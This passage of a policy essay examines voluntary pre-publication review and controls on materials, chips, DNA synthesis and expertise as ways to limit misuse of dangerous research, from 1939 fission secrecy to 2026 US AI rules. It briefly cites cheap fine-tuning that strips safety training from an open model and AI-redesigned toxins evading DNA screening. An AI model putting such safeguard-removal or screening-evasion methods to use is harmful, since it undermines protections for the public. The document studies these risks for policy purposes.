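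Frédéric Joliot, who led the Paris group, rejected the proposal. As far as he knew, only two refugees were behind it, and he doubted that every laboratory would comply. His group might also have had trouble raising money for nuclear power if others published first. They had probably read a news release wrongly reporting that an American team had already announced the Paris group's main result. In April they published an estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). Scientists in Britain and Germany then alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

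A year later, with Germany overrunning France, American physicists accepted a stricter arrangement. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin proposed a review committee under the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's 1945 account of the bomb project, journal editors sent doubtful papers on fission to Breit, who usually circulated them to a small group of physicists and then told the editors whether to print them. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates. The National Academies' *The Academy in World War II* reports that 237 journals were cooperating within a year.

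No law required any of this. The physicist Ernest Lawrence wrote to Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier, but that the country was now "essentially on a war basis".

Smyth considered the arrangement very successful, but there were few papers to review because war work soon absorbed most American physicists. The committee started too late to catch one important letter, which reported the first step towards making plutonium. The *Physical Review* printed it in June 1940 because the physicists who wrote it had not seen the connection with fission.

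The best evidence that secrecy mattered comes from a result that Fermi withheld at a senior colleague's request, without the committee's involvement. He and a student had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so it could be used in a reactor. German scientists later measured carbon's absorption incorrectly and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. But withholding it helped only because the Germans made a mistake that nobody at Columbia could have counted on.

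Withholding research from publication can also reveal information. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing fission research, concluded that the United States was working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

Scientists whose papers were withheld still received credit for their work. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) describes how the editor of the *Physical Review* prepared 18 withheld letters and articles for publication in 1946. They included work reporting the discovery of plutonium, and two of its authors later shared a Nobel Prize.

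### Cryptography

In peacetime, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, similarly worried that academic papers on cryptography, the study of codes, would help other governments make codes it could not break. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes two early conflicts over cryptography research. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing from his home address, warned a professional society that a planned symposium might break export law. The next year the Patent Office ordered the computer scientist George Davida to keep an encryption device secret, then withdrew the order after protests.

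In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities and colleges, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group, whose nine members included academics and the NSA's general counsel. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy the country needed. It recommended that the NSA invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to journals. The agency would reply promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors and journals could still ignore the advice.

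By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers and objected to two, and it settled both objections with the authors to everyone's satisfaction. The field published fewer than 100 papers a year, so 46 was a substantial share. But Wallerstein does not count the authors who declined the invitation, and it is hard to tell from two disputes what authors would do if the agency asked them to give up something important.

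Davida voted against the plan. He thought that reviewers would struggle to separate basic research from knowledge useful in real systems, and that voluntary review could be a first step towards compulsion. The NSA feared that a "blockbuster" paper would get out, because journals were circulating each manuscript while the agency read it.

In 1989, Xerox showed the NSA a paper on new encryption methods by Ralph Merkle, a Xerox researcher. The NSA objected, and Xerox agreed not to publish the paper. Someone who had received a copy for comment passed it to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

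Wallerstein doubted that the plan would work as well in other fields. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and a government agency that understood their papers.

### Journal editors and biological weapons

Biology had neither advantage. After the anthrax letters of 2001, US officials worried that research papers could help terrorists make biological weapons. In January 2003 a group made up mostly of journal editors met in Washington and agreed on the *Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (Journal Editors and Authors Group, 2003). The group agreed that if an editor concluded that the potential harm of publishing a paper outweighed the benefits, the authors should modify it or the journal should not publish it. The group admitted that it could not yet list or define what information was dangerous.

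The signatories included the editors of *Science* and *Nature* and two US government officials. According to Hagmann, in *Scientific publishers consider censoring "dangerous" research*, the virologist Eckard Wimmer, who signed, said scientists had heard warnings that the government might "put the screws on". The editors were partly trying to prevent regulation.

The table gives the early results, from Hagmann and from Rappert (2014), in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*

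| Journals | Submissions | Flagged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Society for Microbiology, 2001–2002 | 14,000 | 2 | Published with minor changes |
| *PNAS*, two months in early 2003 | More than 2,000 | 20 | Published unaltered |
| American Society for Microbiology, after the statement | 16,000 | 3 | Extra security review |
| Nature Publishing Group, 2005–2008 (biology only) | 74,000 | 28 | None refused on security grounds |

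Apart from *PNAS*, which flagged papers simply for dealing with dangerous pathogens, the journals flagged about one submission in 3,000. The hypothetical licensing office described earlier would have reviewed one paper in 100. If the editors were right about which papers to flag, review can take very little work, because hardly any papers need it.

The editors may also have missed dangerous papers. Rappert points out that many organisations thought scientists were largely unaware of how others could misuse their work, and that the review procedures did not specify how to weigh future harms against benefits. Falkow (2003), in *"Statement on scientific publication and security" fails to provide necessary guidelines*, made a similar complaint. He told the *New York Times* that even after 50 years in the field he could not make such judgements, and he did not see how editors could.

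Many journals had no procedure for such reviews. *One Study, Two Paths* describes a survey by David Resnik and colleagues in which 155 of 400 life-science journals replied. Only 7.7% of those had a written policy on research that could be misused. One editor had handled such papers without having heard the term "dual use". An author whose paper one journal refused could therefore probably find another that would not check whether the research could be misused.

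She could also post it herself on a preprint server, which hosts papers before journals accept them. *Biosecurity in an age of open science* cites an analysis in which 68% of these servers did some screening before posting, though not necessarily for security risks.

Editors can refuse a paper, but according to *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, they have almost always published in full, usually after asking the authors for more detail on safety precautions. The main exception was a US advisory board's 2011 recommendation to leave details out of two bird flu papers.

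### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of fairly convincing prose. The company feared that people would use the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, to produce fake news and spam. It first released a version about a twelfth of that size, then larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. Between releases it gave some outside researchers early access and looked for signs of misuse.

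OpenAI reviewed its own work without government involvement, and staged release let it learn from each small step before taking the next. But by August, two researchers from Brown University had published a model of the same size, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

When OpenAI released the full model, it reported no strong evidence of misuse. This could be because the delay gave people time to prepare or because the model was never very dangerous.

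### The executive order of June 2026

The US government now asks to see some AI models before their release. President Trump signed an order about this on 2 June 2026 (Executive Order 14409 in the Federal Register). Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May.

The text is in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The NSA's director decides which models have advanced enough cyber capabilities to count as "covered frontier models", using a classified testing process. Under a voluntary framework, developers can:

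- ask the government whether a model under development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose the partners, who get early access partly to help secure critical infrastructure.

The 30 days therefore run before the release to partners. The order does not limit how long the public may have to wait after that. According to the Washington lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the May draft allowed the government up to 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14.

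Under Section 3(c), this part of the order cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing of AI models. But the law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), describes "significant institutional architecture" behind the voluntary review.

Before the framework existed, one developer previewed its new models' capabilities to the government and, at the government's request, limited their initial release to a small group of partners. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the company's announcement of 26 June but does not name the company. The company had told officials which partners were taking part. It called the limited release a "short-term step" and expected broader availability within weeks.

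Agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the framework. Little about it was public two weeks later. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) called the programme "secretive" and reported that it apparently excludes models whose weights anyone can download. If so, the government is reviewing only models that developers can still withdraw after release.

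The order does not require the government to publish how many models it has tested, what it found or whether any developer changed its plans. It also gives developers no appeal, unlike the cryptographers' plan. An appeal would be useful because the NSA has its own interests, as it did in cryptography. It breaks into foreign computers, so it may want to keep a model that finds software flaws away from the people who would use it to fix them.

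### When voluntary review is likely to work

Voluntary review works best when few people hold the information, because reviewers can then contact all of them and notice who has not replied. In 1939 nearly all important American physics papers went through one editor's office, but no office today handles most of the world's biology papers. Only a few companies can train the most capable AI models, but the GPT-2 case suggests that others may soon match any given level of capability. Reviewing a model may therefore provide only months to prepare, which is still useful if companies use the time to repair vulnerable software.

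Voluntary review also requires the people who hold the information to agree about the threat. American physicists accepted in 1940 much of the restraint on publication that had failed in 1939, mainly because of the war. Biologists still disagree about whether publishing dangerous results helps attackers or defenders more. Nicholas Cozzarelli, who was editor of *PNAS* in 2003 and signed the statement, argued that anything useful to terrorists would also be useful against them.

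Quick answers matter because an author who waits may lose the credit for being first, and a company may lose sales. The NSA's review hardly delayed cryptographers, but only because journals were reviewing the papers at the same time, which also meant that a copy could get out. A fixed limit like the order's 30 days is a reasonable compromise for AI models, since a developer can show the government a model without giving copies to anyone else.

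Voluntary review can't stop a holder who doesn't submit, however good the reviewers are. How much this matters depends on why he stays out. In the earlier example, ten laboratories have the same hazardous result and each has a 5% chance of wrongly publishing it. If reviewers always catch the mistake, the chance of release falls from 40% to 5% when nine laboratories take part, but only to about 23% when five do. Partial participation therefore helps against the honest mistakes behind the unilateralist's curse. It helps much less against someone like Joliot, who had considered the arguments for secrecy and decided to publish.

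Most of these schemes do not cover authors abroad. Breit's committee reviewed papers for American journals, and could work partly because Britain, France and Germany had imposed their own secrecy when war broke out. No comparable foreign restrictions support the June 2026 order. MacCarthy observes that American start-ups widely use Chinese open models, and suggests making compliance with US safety rules a condition of selling any AI model in the United States. That might reach foreign developers, but compliance would no longer be voluntary.

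Whether the current arrangement is really voluntary is already in doubt. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department restricted the two Anthropic models. Section 3(c) didn't prevent this, because it limits only what that section of the order authorises, and Commerce relied on export control law instead. MacCarthy calls the framework "voluntary in name only", since any company that does not cooperate faces the threat of export controls.

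This kind of pressure probably makes more developers take part. But it could lead a court to treat the scheme as a prior restraint, as the Supreme Court did with Rhode Island's advisory lists of objectionable books. A developer that expects a bad test result to bring a licence requirement also has a reason not to ask for the test.

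## Accepting the gap and controlling what comes after

A government that cannot make every author submit to review can leave publication free and control the other things someone needs to misuse the information. A person who downloads instructions for a weapon may still have to buy materials, get hold of a machine, order DNA or find an expert to help, and a government or a seller can refuse at each of these steps.

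This approach mostly avoids the First Amendment problem because it restricts goods and services, not what authors publish. It also works the same way whether the information came from a journal, a thief or a foreign laboratory. In the earlier formula for the value of review, these controls lower H, the harm from a hazardous publication. With the invented numbers used there, review had a value of 18.7. If controls on materials prevented 90% of the harm, H would fall from 1,000 to 100 and the value of review would fall to 0.7. A country with strong controls on materials therefore has much less reason to review manuscripts. But these controls don't help if a misuser already has everything except the information.

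### Materials and equipment

Nuclear weapons are the strongest case for this approach. Anyone can read roughly how a hydrogen bomb works, partly because of an article in *The Progressive*, but a bomb still needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Few facilities make these materials, hardly anyone has an ordinary use for them, and international inspectors can measure how much a country has.

Chemicals are harder to control because industry uses many ingredients of chemical weapons in large amounts. The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty that nearly every country has joined, requires members to declare plants that handle more than set quantities of listed chemicals and to accept inspections. This system is much better at finding a factory than a small workshop.

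Biological materials reproduce, so a government cannot rely on counting them. American laboratories must register before they hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, but some of those organisms also occur in nature. The Australia Group's members control exports of larger fermenters, which makers of vaccines and food also buy. Export controls do not apply when an American buys such equipment from an American supplier for use in the United States.

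### Help from experts

Section 744.6 of the EAR, which restricts Americans' help to certain weapons programmes, still matters after publication because people who have the published document may still need an expert's help when the work goes wrong.

Limits on assistance can take effect quickly. In October 2022 BIS restricted Americans' support for advanced chipmaking in China. According to press reports, American equipment makers began withdrawing staff from a Chinese memory-chip factory within days. The factory still had its machines and manuals but lost people who knew how to keep the machines running.

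These limits work best on large firms, which have lawyers and something to lose. BIS would struggle to notice one engineer giving advice over an encrypted call. Foreign experts can also replace American ones. The network run by the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan, for example, sold uranium enrichment designs, parts and training to several countries without depending on Americans.

### Screening DNA orders

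Someone who wants to use a pathogen's published genome has to turn the sequence into molecules. Most laboratories buy their DNA from specialist companies. Many of these companies compare each order with the genomes of dangerous organisms and check whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. They can do this for domestic and foreign customers alike, even though the genome is public.

Screening has been voluntary in the United States for most private buyers. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, agree to screen, and the group has estimated that they account for about 80% of the market. A 2024 federal framework required federally funded researchers to buy from companies that screen, but in May 2025 an executive order directed officials to revise or replace it. Even with the consortium and the framework in place, someone with private money could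 still buy from a company that does not screen.

Companies that do screen orders also miss dangerous sequences. *Evaluating the robustness of current nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Edison, Toner and Esvelt, 2024) reports that 36 of 38 suppliers shipped disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann and colleagues, 2025) describes using AI to redesign toxins and other dangerous proteins so that they might still work but no longer resembled the originals. Screening software missed many of these designs. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work.

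These results are bad for current practice but fairly encouraging for the approach. The software makers could fix the screening without asking anyone to withdraw a paper, which wouldn't undo its publication anyway. Laboratory machines that make DNA on the spot are a more lasting problem, because labs that use them don't need a supplier, and the DNA goes unscreened unless the machine screens it.

### Computing power and the November 2026 rule

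Computing power is the chokepoint for AI. Developers need thousands of specialised chips to train the largest models, and someone who downloads a finished model still needs chips to run it. Few companies design the best chips, and many of those chips are subject to the EAR wherever they are.

Until recently BIS controlled sales of the chips much more clearly than rentals. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, reports that BIS advised in 2009 that supplying computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed this in 2014. Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips could therefore rent time on them in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips as BIS tightened its controls on China, according to National Law Review's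 *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

BIS announced a rule against this practice on 15 November 2026. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the press release, Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms. It is binding as an interim final rule, but BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

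The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds section 744.24 to the Export Administration Regulations. It requires a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre if the exporter knows the centre will provide a significant volume of computing power to a restricted company. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. BIS will decide applications case by case.

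The requirement applies to volumes above 12 million "aggregate TPP". TPP, or total processing performance, is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000. The threshold is therefore about 750 H100 chips, and The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) attributes the same figure to TechCrunch. Computing power counts towards the threshold whether it comes from one data centre or several operating together.

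The rule applies to more than the first sale:

- **Data centre operators.** If a centre obtained its chips lawfully and later starts supplying a restricted company above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a licence, even though the chips have not moved.
- **Existing customers.** Data centres that were already supplying restricted companies must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), or face future export restrictions.
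- **Customers' customers.** An unrestricted firm that rents the chips to train models for a restricted company, or to provide models to one, can also trigger the requirement.
- **Exporters who do not ask.** If a data centre will not explain how it checks its customers, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of the forbidden use unless the exporter resolves the doubt first.

It also leaves a lot out:

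- **Smaller amounts of computing power.** As Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer point out, it is unclear whether a data centre must add together what it supplies to separate restricted companies.
- **Commercial recommender systems**, such as those that suggest products on a shopping site. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the system must do nothing else, and the exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. A system that generates new content does not qualify.
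- **High-bandwidth memory**, a component that AI chips need, when it falls under its own control list entry.
- **Users with no link to a restricted company**, including a criminal group in Europe.
- **Chips in American data centres**, apparently, because the rule works through exports and through transfers abroad.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except when the recipient is American-owned and the supplier reports it. It also formally repeals the 2025 AI Diffusion Rule.

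WilmerHale call the threshold "notably low", because the Diffusion Rule let companies export more than twice as much without a licence. The threshold makes it much harder to rent enough chips for the largest models, but a company could still train a model like DeepSeek's V3 while staying below it. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported that the final training run for V3, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on a variant of the H100 with the same TPP. That would take about five months on 750 chips, if the work divided equally well among fewer chips.

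The rule may also be open to challenge in court. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to expand its power over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale therefore thinks it is unclear whether BIS has authority for every part of the rule. BIS maintains that some rentals already needed a licence under its October 2023 controls, including those where a restricted company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. It has asked companies that broke this requirement to come forward.

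The US government has not tried to cut off China's chip supply completely either. A January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) lets exporters apply for licences to sell some advanced chips to China. One condition limits those shipments to half of what American customers receive.

Restricting computing power probably delays rivals. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power as China, but finds that the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. An August 2026 article on Just Security, an online law and policy journal, similarly predicts that export controls will delay rivals but not decide who leads in AI.

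### Khawam's argument about open-weight models

Khawam applies the chokepoint approach to AI models whose weights anyone can download. He would concentrate on what their users still need. His examples are computing power and services that help users customise a model, according to a summary of his article in the Dog Shirt Daily newsletter *Off to Cause a Kerfuffle*. He thinks controls on the weights face legal and practical obstacles, and that open-weight models will probably remain widely available whatever the United States does. He wants officials to work out what their existing tools can do before another crisis makes them improvise.

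This is persuasive for large users. A foreign ministry that wants to adapt a model to its own intelligence work may hire a firm and rent a lot of chips, and BIS can regulate both. It is much less persuasive for small users. Even a model with a trillion parameters can fit in the memory of a single server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, which is about 1% of the November rule's threshold. Customising a model can be cheap too. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) describes removing most of the safety training from a Meta model with one chip and less than $200.

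The chokepoints therefore limit how many copies a user can run and whether that user can train a better model, but they do little to restrict one person running one copy. MacCarthy argues in Tech Policy Press that this is inadequate and that governments need a way to restrict access to models that fail a safety review. The article also quotes the journalist Tony Peng's objection that weights spread worldwide within minutes, so a US ban would stop only law-abiding Americans.

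### Whether information is enough by itself

Controlling materials and assistance makes sense only if someone who wants to misuse published information still needs something more. They may lack tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice and cannot fully write down. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) studied British laboratories trying to copy a new kind of gas laser. None succeeded using written sources alone, and those that built a working laser had been in contact with someone who already had one.

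Nuclear weapons designers also rely on tacit knowledge. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, interviewed American designers and concluded that much of their judgement came from colleagues and tests, so it could fade if the work stopped. They also point out that countries that built the bomb later did not find it easy, even with help. The Soviet Union received a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs in 1945 and did not test its copy until 1949. But Soviet engineers spent much of that time finding uranium and building reactors, so the delay may have had more to do with materials than skill.

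Biological weapons provide better evidence, because the materials are easier to get. *Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2014) draws on interviews with former Soviet and American weapons scientists. Staff at Stepnogorsk, a plant in Soviet Kazakhstan, took years to produce an anthrax weapon that another Soviet facility had already developed, even though they had that facility's written procedures and help from some of its staff.

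Terrorists have had similar trouble. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig and colleagues, 2011) describes the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The cult had money, trained scientists and several years, but its biological attacks apparently killed nobody. Its nerve gas killed more than a dozen people. The need for tacit knowledge made the cult less dangerous than its leaders wanted but did not stop it.

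Historians can study only the programmes they know about, and those programmes worked with older tools. Revill and Jefferson warn in *Tacit knowledge and the biological weapons regime* (2014) that the barriers created by tacit knowledge can weaken as companies turn difficult techniques into kits and services.

The most direct recent test is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet, and about half could also use AI language models. Four people with the models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five (6.6%) with only the internet. With so few completions, the trial could not have detected a modest difference in completion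 rates.

The participants with AI models did somewhat better on most individual tasks. For example, 68.8% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others. Hong and colleagues estimated afterwards that the models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but their range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean that the models made success less likely.

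The novices in the internet-only group had a laboratory, materials and the whole open literature, and more than nine in ten still failed. This supports the claim that information alone is usually not enough. But success becomes more likely when many people try. If each of ten novices had an independent 6.6% chance, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 50%. Completing the core sequence is a long way from making a weapon, but the trial did not test experienced biologists or people with a year to practise.

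The models were also from mid-2025, and no comparable published trial seems to have tested models from 2026. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) found a much larger effect on computer-based work, where novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as novices without them. AI may therefore be removing the need for expertise in planning and troubleshooting faster than the need for hands-on skill.

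### When there is nothing scarce to control

Attack software requires no special skills or materials to use. An attacker can copy a published program for free and run it on an ordinary computer, often without understanding how it works. BIS has required licenses to export some hacking tools since 2022, but not tools that somebody has posted openly.

In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that had apparently come from the NSA. On 12 May attackers used one of them, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows, to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment. WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. The United States later blamed North Korea, which was already under some of the strictest trade controls in the world. Those controls made no difference because the attackers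 did not need to import anything.

Most of what remains is defence, such as fixing the flaw, taking down the attackers' servers and prosecuting people who can be caught. Microsoft released a fix for the Windows flaw in March, a month before the leak and two months before WannaCry, but many organisations had not installed it. An AI model that finds flaws in software would have the same advantage as the leaked tool once its weights were public. A rule about large data centres would affect how many attacks someone could run at once, but would not stop them from running one.

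### The defensive case for open release

Supporters of openness argue that publication also helps defenders, and there is evidence for this in software. Security staff use public attack tools to test their own networks, and software makers have more reason to fix a flaw once it is public. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora and colleagues, 2010) estimated that disclosure made a software maker nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. But a fix protects only those who install it, so attackers can still use the flaw against everyone else.

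Publication can help defenders in biology too. Chinese scientists posted the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and developers began designing vaccines from it within days, without a sample of the virus. Regulators approved the first of those vaccines for general use that December. Openness was clearly right for a natural outbreak. But if someone used a published method to start an outbreak deliberately, defenders would again need months to develop a vaccine, unless one already existed.

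The defensive argument for open AI models is that a hospital or a small software project can use one to look for flaws in its code without sending that code to an outside company, and that independent researchers can examine the model directly. Much of the case for open models is commercial, however. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* argues that open weights let many hosting firms offer the same model, which pushes its price towards the cost of computing. It proposes that leading American developers release open models on a regular schedule, each only after passing an independent risk evaluation, in return for legal permission to cooperate on security.

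## Research that reveals dangerous capabilities

A scientist planning an experiment often cannot tell whether the result will be dangerous, and a result that would help an attacker may also help doctors prepare for a natural epidemic. In 2011 two papers on bird flu raised both problems. The United States asked the scientists to hold back details, while the Netherlands required an export licence for one of the papers.

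### The two H5N1 papers

By 2011 the H5N1 bird flu virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. They had probably caught it from birds, and it did not spread from person to person. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had altered the virus so that it passed through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for humans. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who ran laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had a similar result. The US government had funded both projects. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

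The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government on biological research that people could misuse, reviewed both manuscripts. The board had no legal power over publication, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reports that in December 2011 it voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full. It wanted the journals to print the findings but give the details needed to repeat the experiments only to authorised researchers. It thought the benefits for vaccines and for monitoring wild birds did not justify the risk.

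Fouchier disagreed about the benefits and the risk. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* quotes his view that countries with H5N1 outbreaks needed to know which mutations to look for, so that they could act aggressively if one appeared. Critics doubted that these countries analysed enough virus samples, or analysed them quickly enough, to use a list of mutations. Fouchier also thought terrorists had much easier options than altering a flu virus.

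In January 2012 about 40 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work. It lasted about a year, as Rappert recounts.

The board's plan needed someone to decide who should get the missing details and to send them securely, but no system existed for this. Partly for this reason, a World Health Organization meeting in February favoured publishing in full after a delay. An American might also have needed an export licence to send the withheld details to a flu laboratory in Indonesia, because the Commerce Control List covers technology for producing certain pathogens and the fundamental research exclusion does not cover results that scientists agree to keep back for security reasons.

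In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions and reversed itself. It concluded that the revised papers would not immediately enable misuse, and approved Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in early May. Fouchier's took longer because of the Dutch government, according to *Flu researcher Ron Fouchier loses legal fight Over H5N1* (2017).

No misuse of either paper has come to light since. That fits Fouchier's view that the work was too difficult to misuse, but there would also be none if the papers were dangerous and nobody capable had yet tried to misuse them.

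### The Dutch export licence

Under EU export rules, controlled technology needs a licence to leave the Union unless it is already public or comes from basic scientific research. Many Dutch officials wanted to block Fouchier's H5N1 paper outright but had no law that let them (Arms Control Law, *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research*, 2015), so they turned to export control. Fouchier at first refused to apply for a licence. He could have faced up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000, and he eventually applied under protest. The government granted the licence on 27 April 2012 (CIDRAP News, *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study*, 2012), and *Science* published the paper in June.

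*Science* and the American board had received the first version months earlier, so the licensing decision came too late to keep the work inside the Netherlands. But a refusal could still have prevented publication of the revised paper.

The Rotterdam paper was controlled technology in the Netherlands, and sending it to a journal in Washington was an export. Kawaoka's group in Wisconsin needed no export licence for a paper with much the same conclusion, because the EAR let authors submit papers for open publication without one.

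Erasmus sued to overturn the licence requirement, but in September 2013 a court in Haarlem ruled for the government. The court relied partly on a United Nations Security Council resolution that obliges countries to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. According to DutchNews' *Publishing research about disease-carrying virus needs export permit* (2013), it found that publishing without a licence would have broken European law. CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reported that similar Dutch studies would also need a licence.

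In 2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling. It reasoned that Erasmus had asked for a licence and received one, so there was nothing to sue about. This left several questions open:

- whether the research was basic or applied. Fouchier called it fundamental, but at other times he described it as a way to prevent bird flu or find vaccines.
- whether the government could demand a licence for a manuscript at all
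- whether an author needs one to publish in a Dutch or other EU journal that foreigners can read online
- whether a scientist needs one to give a conference talk abroad.

Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity researcher interviewed by Arms Control Law, thought that scientists would keep applying for licences, and that anyone who objected would have to sue before applying. A scientist who wants to test the rule must therefore either hold back the paper while the courts decide or publish it and risk prosecution. Few would do either for one paper, which probably explains why the rule is still so unclear.

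The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences wanted an independent commission that scientists could consult throughout a project. The government rejected the proposal in October 2014 because it thought its own export control and biosecurity offices had enough expertise. Those offices can judge whether a paper matches a control list, but a scientist starting an experiment may not want to seek advice from an office that can later stop the paper.

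### Classification and NSDD-189

The US government had limited its own power to do what the Dutch did. In the early 1980s, officials worried that Soviet-bloc scientists were collecting American technology at universities and conferences. In 1982, authors withdrew about 100 papers from an optics conference in San Diego because the Defense Department objected. A National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, then concluded that open research accounted for little of the technology lost to the Soviet bloc.

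In September 1985 President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which covers federally funded fundamental research at colleges, universities and laboratories. If national security requires control over the results, the funding agency must classify them. The agency should decide whether to classify before it awards the money, and periodically review its grants for possible classification. The government may not otherwise restrict how scientists conduct or report unclassified fundamental research, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

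A scientist who does not want to work in secret can therefore refuse the grant at the start. Classified work also requires security clearances and secure rooms, so an agency has a practical reason not to classify research merely because it is sensitive. The directive's weakness is its assumption that officials can recognise dangerous research before anyone has done it. Because the directive is a presidential policy, a later president can also revoke it.

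Classification would hardly have worked for the H5N1 papers. Nobody had classified the projects at the start, Fouchier's staff were foreigners without American security clearances, and he had already described the result in public. The executive order on classification also covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, and research done under a university grant does not normally qualify. Asking the researchers to leave out details was almost the only option left.

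### US rules on risky biology

In March 2012, the same week the advisory board changed its mind, the government adopted its first general policy on "dual use research of concern", meaning biological research that others could readily misuse. If an agency could not reduce a project's risk enough, it could ask for voluntary redaction, classify the work in line with NSDD-189, or stop funding it. Later policies had universities do more of the reviewing. From 2014 to 2017, the government also suspended funding for some experiments that might have made flu viruses or the SARS and MERS coronaviruses more dangerous.

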